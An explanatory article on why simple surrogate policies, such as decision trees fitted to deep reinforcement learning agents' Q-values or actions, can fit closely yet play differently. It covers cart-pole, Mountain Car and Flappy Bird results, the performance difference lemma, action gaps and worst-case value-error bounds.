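# Why surrogate models with high regression fidelity can still fail to reproduce behavior

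## What is a surrogate policy, and what would it mean for it to reproduce behavior?

A surrogate policy is a model, usually a simple one, that researchers fit to the outputs of a trained decision-making system to explain the system or replace it. The original system, called the agent throughout, is typically a deep neural network trained by reinforcement learning. During training, it tried actions, received numerical rewards, and adjusted its weights to favor actions that brought more reward. Nobody can read a strategy off the thousands or millions of weights in such a network, but an engineer can check a decision tree with a handful of branches, or a formula with four coefficients, by hand and sometimes prove properties of it.

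A surrogate policy is useful only if it does what the agent does, and the usual evidence for that is regression fidelity. This is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the agent's, measured by squared error, absolute error or R² (the share of the variation in the agent's outputs that the surrogate accounts for). It is weaker evidence than it looks, because Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018) found in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* that an approximate fit to the agent's numbers did not imply a good match in play. Explaining that result requires defining what it means for a surrogate to do what the agent does.

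### Cart-pole and the basic terms

Cart-pole is a standard test problem for control. A pole stands on a cart, hinged at its foot, and the cart slides along a frictionless track. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page defines the state, or the situation at one moment, by four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The two actions push the cart left or right with a fixed force. Every step earns a reward of 1. An episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle, or 500 steps have passed (200 in the older version). All four numbers start at random values between −0.05 and 0.05, so the pole begins almost upright.

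A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. A rollout is a run in which a policy acts in the environment and its actions affect what happens next. The total reward from one rollout is the return. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on key concepts in reinforcement learning, describes the agent's goal as maximizing this return. On cart-pole, the return is the number of steps before the episode ends. J(policy) is a policy's average return over many rollouts.

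The value V(s) is the average reward a policy will collect from state s onward. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected reward after taking action a in state s *and then following the policy*. Suppose the pole leans slightly right with 400 steps to go. A push to the right moves the cart back under the pole, and a good agent then collects all 400 points. A push to the left is a mistake, but if the agent can still recover, that push also has a Q-value of 400. At a lean of 11 degrees, the same wrong push might end the rollout within a few steps, so its Q-value would be only a few points.

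A policy's state distribution is how often it visits each state. A good cart-pole policy keeps the pole close to upright nearly all the time, and almost never reaches the eight-degree leans that are common under a clumsy policy. The physics is identical in both cases, so the difference in states comes from the policies.

### How researchers make a surrogate

The basic recipe has hardly changed in years: run the agent, record the states, query the agent for its output in each, and fit a simple model to the pairs. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, follow it, with 1,000 episodes per agent on their main tasks and 200 on cart-pole, and fit decision trees, linear regressions and logistic regressions to the actions. One of their cart-pole surrogates fits on a line:

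0.594 + 1.48 × position + 1.26 × velocity + 3.97 × angle + 2.62 × angular velocity

The higher the sum, the stronger the case for pushing right. The angle carries the largest coefficient, which is about what one would hope.

In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) started with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates a Q-value for each action and takes the action with the largest. Theirs had 38,531 parameters and scored the full 200 points in each of 100 test episodes of the older cart-pole. They recorded 750 episodes and balanced the data equally between actions, which gave 148,452 labeled states. The smallest ordinary decision tree that reached 200 had six parameters, a variable and a threshold for each of its three yes-or-no questions.

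Dahlin and colleagues fitted their trees to the agent's actions, while Liu and colleagues fitted theirs to its Q-values, using a separate tree for each action and a small linear model in every leaf. This second kind of surrogate predicts a Q-value for each action, and its policy is to take the action with the higher prediction. Q-values carry more information than actions alone because they also show how much better one action looks than another. Regression fidelity is the natural score for this kind of surrogate, and Liu and colleagues report absolute and root-mean-square errors on held-out data.

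A surrogate's fidelity score also depends on which states are used. Liu and colleagues saved everything the agent met during its own training and labelled it afterwards with the finished network's Q-values. They also let the finished network play, with some random exploration, and labelled the states as it went. They warn that the training record contains many visits to poor states, which makes it hard for a surrogate to learn to achieve the best return. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), which concerns surrogates of classifiers, defines fidelity as agreement under a specified distribution of inputs, which need not be the one used for fitting.

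### Four things "the same behavior" can mean

People use "reproduces the agent's behavior" to mean four different things, often without saying which. The surrogate might choose the same action as the agent in the same state, produce the same distribution of trajectories (the whole sequence of states and actions in a rollout), earn the same return, or respond in the same way when conditions change.

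Of the four senses, choosing the same action in the same state is the closest to statistical goodness of fit. It is measured by action agreement, the share of states in which the surrogate and the original policy choose the same action. Like regression fidelity, action agreement must be reported with the set of states used to compute it. Dahlin and colleagues computed it for cart-pole on a grid with ten values for each of the four variables. They point out that every episode starts near upright, so a competent controller will rarely meet many of the states on that grid. They offer this as a possible reason why agreement on the grid did not track performance for some of their trees. Perfect agreement in every state would reproduce behavior in all four senses, but small trees do not achieve it.

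A master's project, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026), illustrates how a surrogate can match an agent's reward but not its trajectories. It used an inverted pendulum, which is cart-pole with a continuous force in place of two fixed pushes. Al-Tamari and Kadour added noise to the agent's actions while recording, so that the data would include recoveries from near-failure, and fitted a decision tree at most seven levels deep. On recorded states, the tree's forces closely matched the agent's. In 50 test episodes, the tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps every time, as the agent did. But the agent holds the pole nearly still with small, smooth forces, whereas the tree jumps rapidly between opposite forces and the pole swings back and forth between two angles. The reward for staying up does not measure this difference.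 This is one small experiment on an easy task, but there is little doubt about the cause, since a tree has a finite number of force levels and holding a pole still takes finely graded ones. Al-Tamari and Kadour note that the rapid switching could cause severe wear on real hardware.

Policies that behave differently can earn the same return. A policy that balances the pole at the left end of the track and one that balances it in the middle both score 500. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial environment with a huge number of equally good policies and trained a learner to match an expert's return. The gap in return shrank quickly, but the distance between the learner's trajectories and the expert's did not shrink.

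A better fit also does not necessarily bring a surrogate's return closer to the agent's. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, Qian and colleagues fitted a tree that agreed with one agent on 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of its return. A logistic regression agreed with the same agent on 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of its return. Both surrogates miss the agent's return by a factor of about two.

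The remaining case is changed conditions, such as a longer pole, a gust of wind or an unusual starting position. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, give a clear example from a toy version of the video game Pong in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen must keep a ball in play. Their neural network and the 31-node tree they extracted from it both scored a perfect 250 averaged over 50 rollouts. They then used an automatic solver to search an entire region of starting states for one that would make the tree lose, and it found a failure that the ordinary rollouts had not revealed. When the ball starts near one side, the tree can make the paddle jitter back and forth and miss the ball. The original network did not fail there, though it may fail somewhere else, which they had no way to check.

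A surrogate that matches the original policy's trajectories must also match its return, but a surrogate can earn the same return by following different trajectories, as the swinging pendulum shows. Neither kind of match shows how the surrogate behaves in states that no test rollout reached.

### Built to perform, or built to explain

Which of these to aim for depends on what the surrogate is for. Bewley's *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* (2020) discusses this choice, using "white box" for a readable model and "black box" for an opaque one. It starts from a point Zhi-Hua Zhou made in 2004 about extracting rules from neural networks. When the network is wrong on an input, the rules can copy its answer, which improves fidelity, or give the right answer, which improves accuracy, but they cannot do both. Zhou's advice on this fidelity-accuracy dilemma was to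 choose one of the two. Someone who wants to replace the network should choose accuracy and treat the network as an intermediate step. Someone who wants to understand the network should choose fidelity, and should consider it a flaw if the rules outperform the network, because such rules hide its weaknesses.

The dilemma is worse for agents because there is no list of correct actions against which to measure accuracy. The closest substitute is return, but many very different policies can have the same return. Fidelity is also ambiguous, because it can be measured on the states the agent visits, the states the surrogate visits, or a selection of interesting states, and the three scores will generally differ.

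Suppose a cart-pole agent drifts slowly to the right and runs off the track at step 450. A surrogate built to replace the agent should not drift, but one built to explain it must drift at the same speed, or it misses the most important fact about the agent. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports a LunarLander tree that did much better than the network it came from, perhaps because the network had overfitted. That improvement makes the tree more attractive to deploy but suspect as an explanation of the network.

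Bewley criticizes researchers for often optimizing one of these measures and then evaluating on another, a practice that continues. Qian and colleagues present their surrogates as a way to understand agents, yet they treat return as the primary measure and fidelity as a secondary diagnostic. *ORCAID* (2026), on readable rules for agents with continuous actions, reports the two separately, using the ratio of surrogate reward to agent reward for one and squared error for the other. Some work uses surrogates only for explanation. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a tree to extract a description of the agent's behavior, not to replace the agent.

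Bewley argues that nobody should deploy an explanatory surrogate as a policy, just as a soccer club would not field its analytics software. This seems too strong. Explanations of agents are often about behavior over time, such as how an agent keeps a pole up for 500 steps. If a tree meant to capture the agent's rule drops the pole after 30 steps, the tree is missing something the agent uses to keep the pole up, and a rollout is the easiest way to find that out. But a tree that keeps the pole up may do so by different means than the agent, which is why Dahlin and colleagues insist that performance alone does not show a match.

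### What a surrogate's mistakes cost

An exact formula connects individual choices to return. Viano and colleagues, who call it the performance difference lemma, credit it to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). For a surrogate that takes action *a* in state *s* at step *t*, and a task of at most *H* steps, it reads:

$$J(\text{agent}) - J(\text{surrogate}) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \text{surrogate}}\left[ V_t(s_t) - Q_t(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

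V and Q here are the *agent's* true values, and the average runs over the states that the *surrogate* visits. At each step of a surrogate rollout, V is the return the agent would collect from the current state, and Q is the return if the surrogate made this one move and the agent then took over. The sum of the differences V − Q over a rollout, averaged over rollouts, is exactly how much less return the surrogate collects than the agent.

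The proof uses the fact that Q at one step equals the reward at that step plus the average V at the next. After substituting this into the sum, every V after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. This leaves V at the starting state, which averages to J(agent), minus the surrogate's total reward, which averages to J(surrogate). Bastani and colleagues prove the same result with J as a cost, so their signs are reversed.

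Suppose a cart-pole agent always lasts 500 steps. A surrogate runs for 100 steps and disagrees with the agent on 40 of them, but each time it leaves the pole in a position from which the agent could still reach step 500. Those 40 disagreements lose nothing, because V and Q are equal at each one. At step 101 the surrogate pushes the wrong way, and now even the agent could keep going only through step 110. V was 400 and Q is 10, so this one push loses 390 steps. If the surrogate then does as well as possible, the episode ends at step 110, which is 390 steps short of the agent's 500.

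An average regression error leaves out two things that the identity contains. One is which states count. The error is an average over recorded states, usually the agent's, and the cost is a sum over the surrogate's. If the surrogate drifts into leans that the agent never met, the states that decide its return are missing from the score. (One can exchange the two policies and sum over the agent's states instead, but then V and Q have to be the surrogate's true values, and a fit to the agent's outputs does not supply those.)

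We also have to decide which differences between actions count. Suppose the agent's Q-values in some state are 301 for right and 300 for left. A surrogate that predicts 321 and 320 has a squared error of 400 on each but makes the same choice as the agent. A surrogate that predicts 300 and 301 has a squared error of only 1 on each but chooses left, the worse action. Squared error penalizes any departure from the agent's Q-values, but what matters for behavior is only which action the surrogate ranks highest and how much value the agent would lose by taking it. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) makes the related criticism that most distillation methods only minimize the distance between the two policies' behavior and don't use the value of actions.

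The V and Q in the identity are true values, meaning the average returns the agent would get if it played on. A deep Q-network's outputs are estimates of similar quantities. Training moves each output toward the reward just received plus the network's own estimate for the next state, so errors in one estimate feed into others. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, so any departure from its choice looks like a loss or at best a tie according to those estimates. But if the other action has a higher true value, the departure is a gain and its term in the sum is negative, which is how a surrogate can outscore the agent it came from.

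Some agents have no Q-values to fit. Networks trained by policy gradients, a family of methods that adjust action probabilities directly, output only those probabilities. For these agents, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability as a stand-in for Q. It measures how strongly the agent prefers an action, not how many points will follow. Measuring true values requires rollouts. Dahlin and colleagues did this for V on cart-pole by starting the network and each tree from 625 different states and comparing their returns. To measure Q, one would force the first action and then let the agent continue.

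## How far apart can good fit and good play be?

A surrogate that predicts Q-values with little error may imitate the agent well or fail completely. The most direct measurements come from a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, who fitted several kinds of regression tree to a deep Q-network's values, scored each tree's fit, and then let each tree play. In Mountain Car, one tree had a typical error of little more than 1% but never reached the goal. Another had two and a half times that error but came closer to the agent's return than any other tree fitted to the same data.

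### The 2018 experiment

Liu and colleagues used three games. In Mountain Car, a car must climb a hill, and often has to back up the opposite slope first to gather speed. Each step subtracts one point from the return, and the game stops after 200 steps, so a return of −200 means the car never reached the top. Cart Pole is the balancing task described above. In Flappy Bird, the player steers a bird between pipes, and the trees took 80-by-80-pixel screen images as input.

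Liu and colleagues used two sources of data, which they call experience training and active play. Experience training is the record of the agent's own training, and active play is new play by the finished network. The training record gave 150,000 steps for Mountain Car, 70,000 for Cart Pole and 20,000 for Flappy Bird, the most that 32 gigabytes of memory could hold. They measured each tree's error on this record by ten-fold cross-validation. In active play, the moves were random at first and gradually became the network's own. They fitted the trees to 30,000 consecutive steps of this play and measured the error on another 10,000.

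The trees differ in what their leaves contain and in how they learn:

- CART is the standard regression tree. Each leaf predicts the average Q-value of the examples that fall into it.
- M5 grows a tree and then prunes it. M5-RT has a constant in each leaf and M5-MT has a linear formula.
- FIMT also has linear formulas, but it updates them after every single example. FIMT-AF is a version with adaptive filters in the leaves.
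- LMUT, the linear model U-tree, is Liu and colleagues' own design. It gathers a small batch of examples, adjusts the formula in each leaf by gradient descent, and splits a leaf when the adjustment no longer helps enough. It chooses the split that leaves the least variance in Q-values on either side.

CART and M5 are batch methods, which need the whole dataset at once, so Liu and colleagues ran only FIMT and LMUT in active play. FIMT was too slow and used too much memory on images. Ten steps of Flappy Bird took 29 minutes and 10.8 gigabytes of memory.

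Each tree then played 100 games. The table shows root-mean-square error (RMSE) and average return.

| Model | Mountain Car RMSE | Mountain Car return | Cart Pole RMSE | Cart Pole return | Flappy Bird RMSE | Flappy Bird return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | – | −126.43 | – | 175.52 | – | 123.42 |
| CART, experience | 0.548 | −157.19 | 34.441 | 100.52 | 0.036 | 79.13 |
| M5-RT, experience | 0.366 | −200.00 | 48.763 | 65.59 | 0.041 | 42.14 |
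| M5-MT, experience | 0.236 | −178.72 | 37.231 | 49.99 | 0.030 | 78.26 |
| FIMT, experience | 5.182 | −190.41 | 65.990 | 42.88 | – | – |
| FIMT-AF, experience | 3.978 | −197.22 | 50.645 | 37.25 | – | – |
| LMUT, experience | 0.944 | −154.57 | 27.404 | 145.80 | 0.043 | 97.62 |
| FIMT, active play | 5.002 | −189.29 | 62.862 | 40.54 | – | – |
| FIMT-AF, active play | 3.704 | −196.86 | 51.592 | 29.05 | – | – |
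| LMUT, active play | 1.015 | −149.91 | 43.841 | 147.91 | 0.050 | 103.32 |

The M5-RT tree had an error of 0.366 in Mountain Car, which is small compared with the best action's Q-values of −29.4 and −25.2 in two example situations from Liu and colleagues. Yet M5-RT never reached the goal, while FIMT, whose error was fourteen times as large, sometimes did.

For Flappy Bird, Liu and colleagues also trained a tree directly by reinforcement learning, with no agent to copy, and it scored 78.51. M5-MT had the lowest RMSE of any tree in that game but scored 78.26, so its close fit to the agent gave it no advantage over a tree trained without one.

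### Does lower error go with higher return?

Spearman's rank correlation gives a rough answer. Rank the trees from lowest to highest RMSE, rank them again from highest to lowest return, and call the difference between a tree's two ranks *d*. For *n* trees, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It equals 1 if better-fitting trees always play better, about 0 if fit and play are unrelated, and −1 if the order is exactly reversed. For the six experience-training trees in Mountain Car, the rank differences are 4 for M5-RT, 3 for LMUT, 2 for M5-MT and FIMT, 1 for CART and 0 for FIMT-AF. The squares add up to 34, so ρ = 1 − 204/210, or about 0.03. The same calculation gives 0.89 for the six trees in Cart Pole and −0.40 for the four in Flappy Bird. (These correlations are this reference's own calculation; Liu and colleagues do not report any.)

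The tree that fits best is sometimes, but not always, the one that plays best. In Cart Pole, the tree with the lowest RMSE also played best, and the tree with the second-lowest RMSE played second best. In Mountain Car, M5-MT had the lowest RMSE but took 24 more steps than LMUT on average.

These samples are very small. Four trees in random order would be perfectly ranked one time in 24. Using mean absolute error instead of RMSE changes the Flappy Bird correlation from −0.40 to 0.20, because LMUT then fits better than M5-RT. The other two correlations stay the same. However, removing M5-RT alone raises the Mountain Car correlation to 0.50.

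### Coverage and optimality

Liu and colleagues explain their results as a tension between coverage (matching the network over a large part of the state space) and optimality (matching it in the states that matter most for return). The batch trees, CART and M5, weight the whole training record equally, including the agent's poor early play. LMUT works through the record in order and fits the later part, when the agent already played well, more closely. FIMT goes too far in that direction because it keeps adapting to the latest examples and never builds adequate formulas in its leaves. In the games they watched, Liu and colleagues saw the batch trees choose poor actions at key moments, such as when the pole was tilting fast to one side.

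The early data harm the batch trees because each tree has a limited number of leaves, and if it uses some for situations that a good player never meets, it has fewer for the situations that come up in good play. RMSE cannot reveal this, because the held-out tenth comes from the same record and contains the same share of poor play. The trees did not learn bad moves from the early data, since every move in the record carries the *finished* network's estimate of its value, and a poor move gets a low estimate.

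The results only partly support this explanation. CART, M5-RT and M5-MT all weight the data equally, so a preference for recent data cannot explain the differences among them. In Mountain Car, CART fits worst of the three but outscores the other two by more than 20 points. Even without favoring recent data, it scores within three points of LMUT.

The trees are also built differently. LMUT grows a separate tree for each action, whereas CART takes the action as one more input to a single tree. If no split on the path to a constant-prediction leaf uses the action, that leaf gives every action the same value, and the tree cannot rank them in that part of the game. Pruning makes this more likely because it removes splits that barely reduce the error, including splits on the action when the actions are almost equally good. This may be why M5-RT, a pruned tree with constant leaves, failed in all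 of its Mountain Car games, though Liu and colleagues did not investigate this.

The obvious test would be to fit the batch trees only to the finished agent's play. Batch methods cannot learn from a stream, but one could save the stream and fit them afterwards. Dahlin and colleagues came close to this in Cart Pole, where a tree with three questions got a perfect score, although they fitted it to actions rather than Q-values. LMUT gained 4.7 points in Mountain Car, 2.1 in Cart Pole and 5.7 in Flappy Bird when it was trained on active play instead of the training record. Those gains are small, but LMUT already favored the later data, so the explanation does not predict large ones.

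A bigger limitation is that Liu and colleagues used one trained agent per game and reported returns without error bars. Another agent with the same score might have been much easier or harder to copy.

### The same kind of tree, fitted to other agents

Green and Sheppard (2024), in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, trained two agents for each of three tasks. They saved a network when it first reached a target score, trained it for at least 1,000 more episodes, and saved it again when it next met the target. The two versions played about equally well. To see which was more robust, they added random noise to the Q-values until play got worse. They then fitted linear model U-trees to both versions in active play, using four combinations of pruning methods, and repeated each fit five times.

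The third task was Acrobot, in which the player swings a jointed chain up to a target height and loses one point per step, up to 500. The ranges below cover the four pruning combinations.

| Task | Agent | Trees' median absolute error | Trees' return | Agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Less robust | 1.13 to 3.30 | 15.2 to 19.4 | 500 |
| Cart Pole | More robust | 1.31 to 1.60 | 53.9 to 74.9 | 500 |
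| Mountain Car | Less robust | 131 to 158 | −200 | −146.5 |
| Mountain Car | More robust | 462 to 497 | −155.5 to −152.8 | −141.3 |
| Acrobot | Less robust | 25.3 to 25.9 | −397.4 to −306.3 | −78.0 |
| Acrobot | More robust | 20.7 to 22.0 | −352.1 to −247.0 | −75.0 |

In Cart Pole, the tree with the smallest error of the eight, 1.13, also had the lowest return, 15.2 steps, compared with 21.4 for a player that pushes at random. Green and Sheppard used a discount factor of 0.99, which reduces the value of each point by 1% per step, so keeping the pole up for the whole game gives a discounted return of about 99. An error of 1.13 is only about 1% of that, but the noise test helps explain why it was still too large. The less robust agent started to play worse once the noise had a typical size of about 0.14, and the more robust one at about 0.26. All the trees' errors were several times larger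 than both of these levels.

The Mountain Car rows look even stranger, since the only trees that reached the goal had three times the error of the others. But the two networks may not have used the same scale, so the raw comparison is weak evidence.

At a discount of 0.99, a penalty of one point per step adds up to at most 100, so errors in the hundreds cannot be on the scale of true returns. Both agents also tolerated noise with a typical size of 44 points or more. Most likely, the networks' outputs had drifted far from true returns but still ranked the actions well. If so, comparing an error of 470 from one network with an error of 140 from another doesn't tell us much about which tree is the better copy.

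The effect of pruning is easier to interpret because the agent stays the same. After fitting, Green and Sheppard removed any leaves that predicted fresh data worse than the branch above them. For the less robust Cart Pole agent, this cut the error from 3.30 to 1.20 in one comparison and from 2.99 to 1.13 in the other. Play did not improve in either comparison and got significantly worse in the second. For the more robust agent, pruning raised the return from 64.4 to 74.9 steps while the error stayed about the same.

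A single tree probably fits worse than its row suggests, because Green and Sheppard averaged the predictions of the five repeated trees before measuring the error. Averaging cancels some of the individual mistakes, but each tree played alone. This affects all the rows and does not explain why trees copied from one agent last three or four times as long as trees copied from another with the same perfect score. Green and Sheppard suspect that the trees' actions lead to states where the less robust agent never learned a good policy, a form of distribution shift.

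### Larger errors that did little harm

A surrogate can also fit less closely and still play well. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022) describes a tree with 681 leaves that copies an agent steering a simulated ship into harbor. The agent sets three thruster forces and two thruster angles, and the tree predicts these five numbers directly rather than Q-values. Its mean absolute error was between 7.6% and 9.3% of each output's range, compared with 1% for M5-RT, yet it hit an obstacle only about 3% more often than the agent did. The largest errors usually came at the start of a run, when the ship was still far from the harbor and had room to correct its course.

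A companion paper, *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (2021), compares three more trees. The best of them had 312 leaves and errors of 1.3% to 2.2%, and it followed the agent's path more closely than the others. But on a route close to the harbor limits, the agent docked and all three trees failed. The paper also points out that the error counts some differences that have no effect, such as a wrong angle for a thruster that is producing no force. The error is also high when a tree reaches the berth by a different but workable path.

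### What later work measured

Few later studies of mimic trees report both fit and play. *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) scored trees by fit and size and did not test how well they play. It fitted the trees to advantages, Q(s, a) − V(s), which remove the part of the value that all actions in a state share. In Flappy Bird, its best tree matched CART's fit with 62 leaves instead of 1,007, and 10 of 12 people preferred the tree's explanations to two alternatives, but how well the tree plays is unknown. The paper also converted VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues designed to extract trees that play well, into a regression tree and scored it on fit.

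No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to directly replicate the 2018 comparison. Recent studies mostly measure agreement on actions, and their results are as mixed as the correlations above. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), agreement and return reached their ceilings together on LunarLander. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a surrogate with 82.9% fidelity that played Ms. Pac-Man badly, and another with 54.7% fidelity that outperformed the agent it imitated at Road Runner.

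## Why can a tiny error in value change the action?

An agent that acts on Q-values uses only their order, but a surrogate's squared error depends mostly on how well it predicts the overall value of the state. In cart-pole, the Q-values for pushing left and pushing right are both near 400 when the pole is almost upright with 400 steps to go, and both near zero when the pole is about to fall. A surrogate that can tell these two situations apart captures most of the variation in the Q-values, but that does not help it choose a push.

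The action gap is the difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values in a state. A surrogate can choose a different action if its errors on those two actions differ by more than this gap.

### Shared errors and differences

Take a state with two actions, and let e₁ and e₂ be the surrogate's errors on them. Their squares add up to

$$e_1^2 + e_2^2 = 2\left(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{(e_1-e_2)^2}{2}$$

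The average error, (e₁ + e₂)/2, moves both predictions up or down together, so only the difference, e₁ − e₂, can change which one is higher. Squared error combines the two parts into one score, which cannot show how much of the error affects the choice.

Suppose the agent's Q-values have a standard deviation of 30, and a surrogate copies them but adds 60 to each. Its mean squared error is 3,600 and the variance of the Q-values is 900, so R² is 1 − 3,600/900 = −3. This is a much worse fit than predicting the average Q-value everywhere, which would give an R² of 0, but the surrogate still chooses the agent's action every time. The added number could vary from state to state, as long as it is the same for every action in a given state.

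Now suppose that the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the action gap is 0.5. R² is 1 − 1/900, or about 0.999. The choice flips if the error on the worse action exceeds the error on the better one by more than 0.5. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.414, so

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(\frac{-0.5}{1.414}\right) \approx 0.36$$

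where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Despite its near-perfect R², the surrogate disagrees with the agent in more than a third of such states.

Reducing the flips to 5% would require errors with a standard deviation of about 0.21, which corresponds to an R² of 0.99995. Even an R² that high does not guarantee that the surrogate ranks actions correctly. If every state has two actions whose values differ by 0.5, a surrogate that predicts the midpoint for both is always off by exactly 0.25. Its R² is 0.99993, but its predictions contain no information about which action is better.

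The 36% figure assumes that the errors are independent. If their correlation is 0.9, so that the surrogate tends to overrate or underrate both actions together, the chance of a flip falls to 13%. If the errors are always equal in size and opposite in sign, it rises to 40%. R² is the same in all three cases. Surrogates with a separate tree for each action, like Liu and colleagues' linear model U-trees, have no mechanism to make the errors for different actions move together.

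### Why action gaps are often small

Some real gaps are even smaller than a gap of 0.5 among values that vary by 30. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) measured the gaps for an agent trained on Seaquest, an Atari submarine game. Across the states the agent visited, the average value was about 15 and the average action gap was about 0.04. They warn that a little noise can reorder actions at this scale. Their network estimates the value of the state in one stream and the advantages, the differences between actions, in another.

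Gaps between action values are small partly because agents act so often. An action that lasts a fraction of a second does little harm if the agent can correct it right afterwards. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) proves that, under suitable smoothness assumptions, the difference between Q(s, a) and V(s) shrinks in proportion to the length of a time step. In the limit of continuous time, Q-values contain no information about which action is best. Halving the time step roughly halves the gap but leaves the value of the state about the same, so a surrogate with the same R² would choose a different action from the original more often. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes dividing the advantage by the length of the time step so that the gap no longer vanishes, a remedy that goes back to Leemon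 Baird's work in the 1990s.

The gap in value between actions is large in some states. Wang, Schaul and colleagues point out that in the racing game Enduro, steering left or right matters only when a collision is near. The average gap can therefore be small even if a few states have large gaps, because the choice hardly matters in many others.

When the top actions have nearly equal values, the agent's own choice between them may be partly an accident. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues found that in a typical setup, such as a deep Q-network on Atari, a handful of learning updates changes the preferred action in a large fraction of states. If training had stopped slightly earlier, the agent would have chosen differently in many states. A surrogate that flips one of these near-ties does act differently from the agent, but it has probably not missed anything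 important about the agent's strategy.

### What a flip costs

By the performance difference lemma, each flip lowers the expected return by the true gap in value between the two actions, so a flip at a gap of 0.5 loses only half a point. But these small losses can add up if flips are frequent. The table continues the example with independent errors of standard deviation 1.

| True action gap | Chance of a flip | Average loss per decision |
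|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 24% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.01 |

The average loss is highest when the gap is about as large as the typical error. Smaller gaps produce more flips, but each flip loses little value, and larger gaps rarely produce flips. If every state in a 500-step game had a gap of 0.5, the surrogate would lose about 90 points, even though no single mistake would lose more than half a point. Real games are less uniform, and a flip can also lead to states where the gaps and errors are larger.

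A surrogate can also disagree with the agent often while losing little value. When the two actions' values differ by 0.1, the surrogate disagrees with the agent almost half the time but loses only 0.05 points per decision.

### The worst case

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, calculated how much a policy can lose by acting on inaccurate values. Their bound is about the *optimal* values. Q\*(s, a) is the expected discounted return after taking action a in state s and then playing as well as possible. If every prediction, for every action in every state, is within ε of Q\*, then the policy that always takes the action with the highest prediction (the greedy policy) loses at most

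$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

compared with optimal play, where γ is the discount factor. With an error of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, this is 2/0.01 = 200.

The proof starts from the state where the greedy policy's loss, L, is largest. The policy chose its action there because that action's predicted value was at least as high as the optimal action's. Each prediction is off by at most ε, so the chosen action is at most 2ε worse. From the next state on, the policy loses at most L, discounted by γ. So L ≤ 2ε + γL, which rearranges to the bound L ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

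A task with one state reaches this limit exactly. One action gives 2 points, the other gives none, and the game never ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, always taking the first action is worth 200. Taking the second action once and the first from then on is worth 0.99 × 200 = 198. A surrogate that predicts 199 for both actions is off by 1 on each, or about half a percent. If it breaks the tie in favor of the second action, it does so at every step and scores 0, a loss of 200.

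Singh and Yee's main theorem covers a slightly different case, in which the approximation gives only a value for each state, V\*(s), and the policy looks one step ahead using the true rewards and transition probabilities. The loss is then at most 2γε/(1 − γ), or 198. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates this as a 1% error in value causing a loss of at most 198%, and calls the bound "pessimistic but finite".

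In cart-pole the bound rules out nothing at this level of error, because even perfect play is worth at most 100 discounted points and no policy could lose 200. Green and Sheppard's cart-pole tree with an error of 1.13 and an average of 15 steps is therefore no surprise to the theory. (Their figure is also a median, and the bound needs the largest error anywhere.)

The bound's reliance on optimal values is also a problem for surrogates, because researchers fit surrogates to the agent's outputs. If the agent's outputs are up to 5 points from Q\* and the surrogate's are up to 1 point from the agent's, ε can be 6, and the bound rises to 1,200. Green and Sheppard's Mountain Car agents played well even though their outputs had probably drifted far from any possible return, which would make ε very large.

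Singh and Yee also warn that a small loss does not always mean near success. In Mountain Car with a discount factor of 0.9, a car that reaches the top after 120 steps has a discounted return of −9.99997. A car that never gets there has a return of −10, which is only 0.00003 lower.

### When the loss is much smaller

The worst case requires a serious mistake at every step, and most tasks don't have that many opportunities for one. In *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Farahmand (2011) sought to explain why agents often act almost optimally while their value estimates are still far off. In Mountain Car, one of his examples, the agent can take the optimal number of steps despite inaccurate values.

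Farahmand's argument starts from a single state with two actions whose true values differ by some gap. If the error in each estimated value is smaller than half the gap, the estimates rank the actions correctly, and reducing the errors further doesn't improve the choice. If each error is at most ε and the ranking does change, the gap is at most 2ε, so choosing the wrong action loses at most 2ε in value. Small errors can therefore change the action only in states with small gaps, and a large loss from one decision requires a large error.

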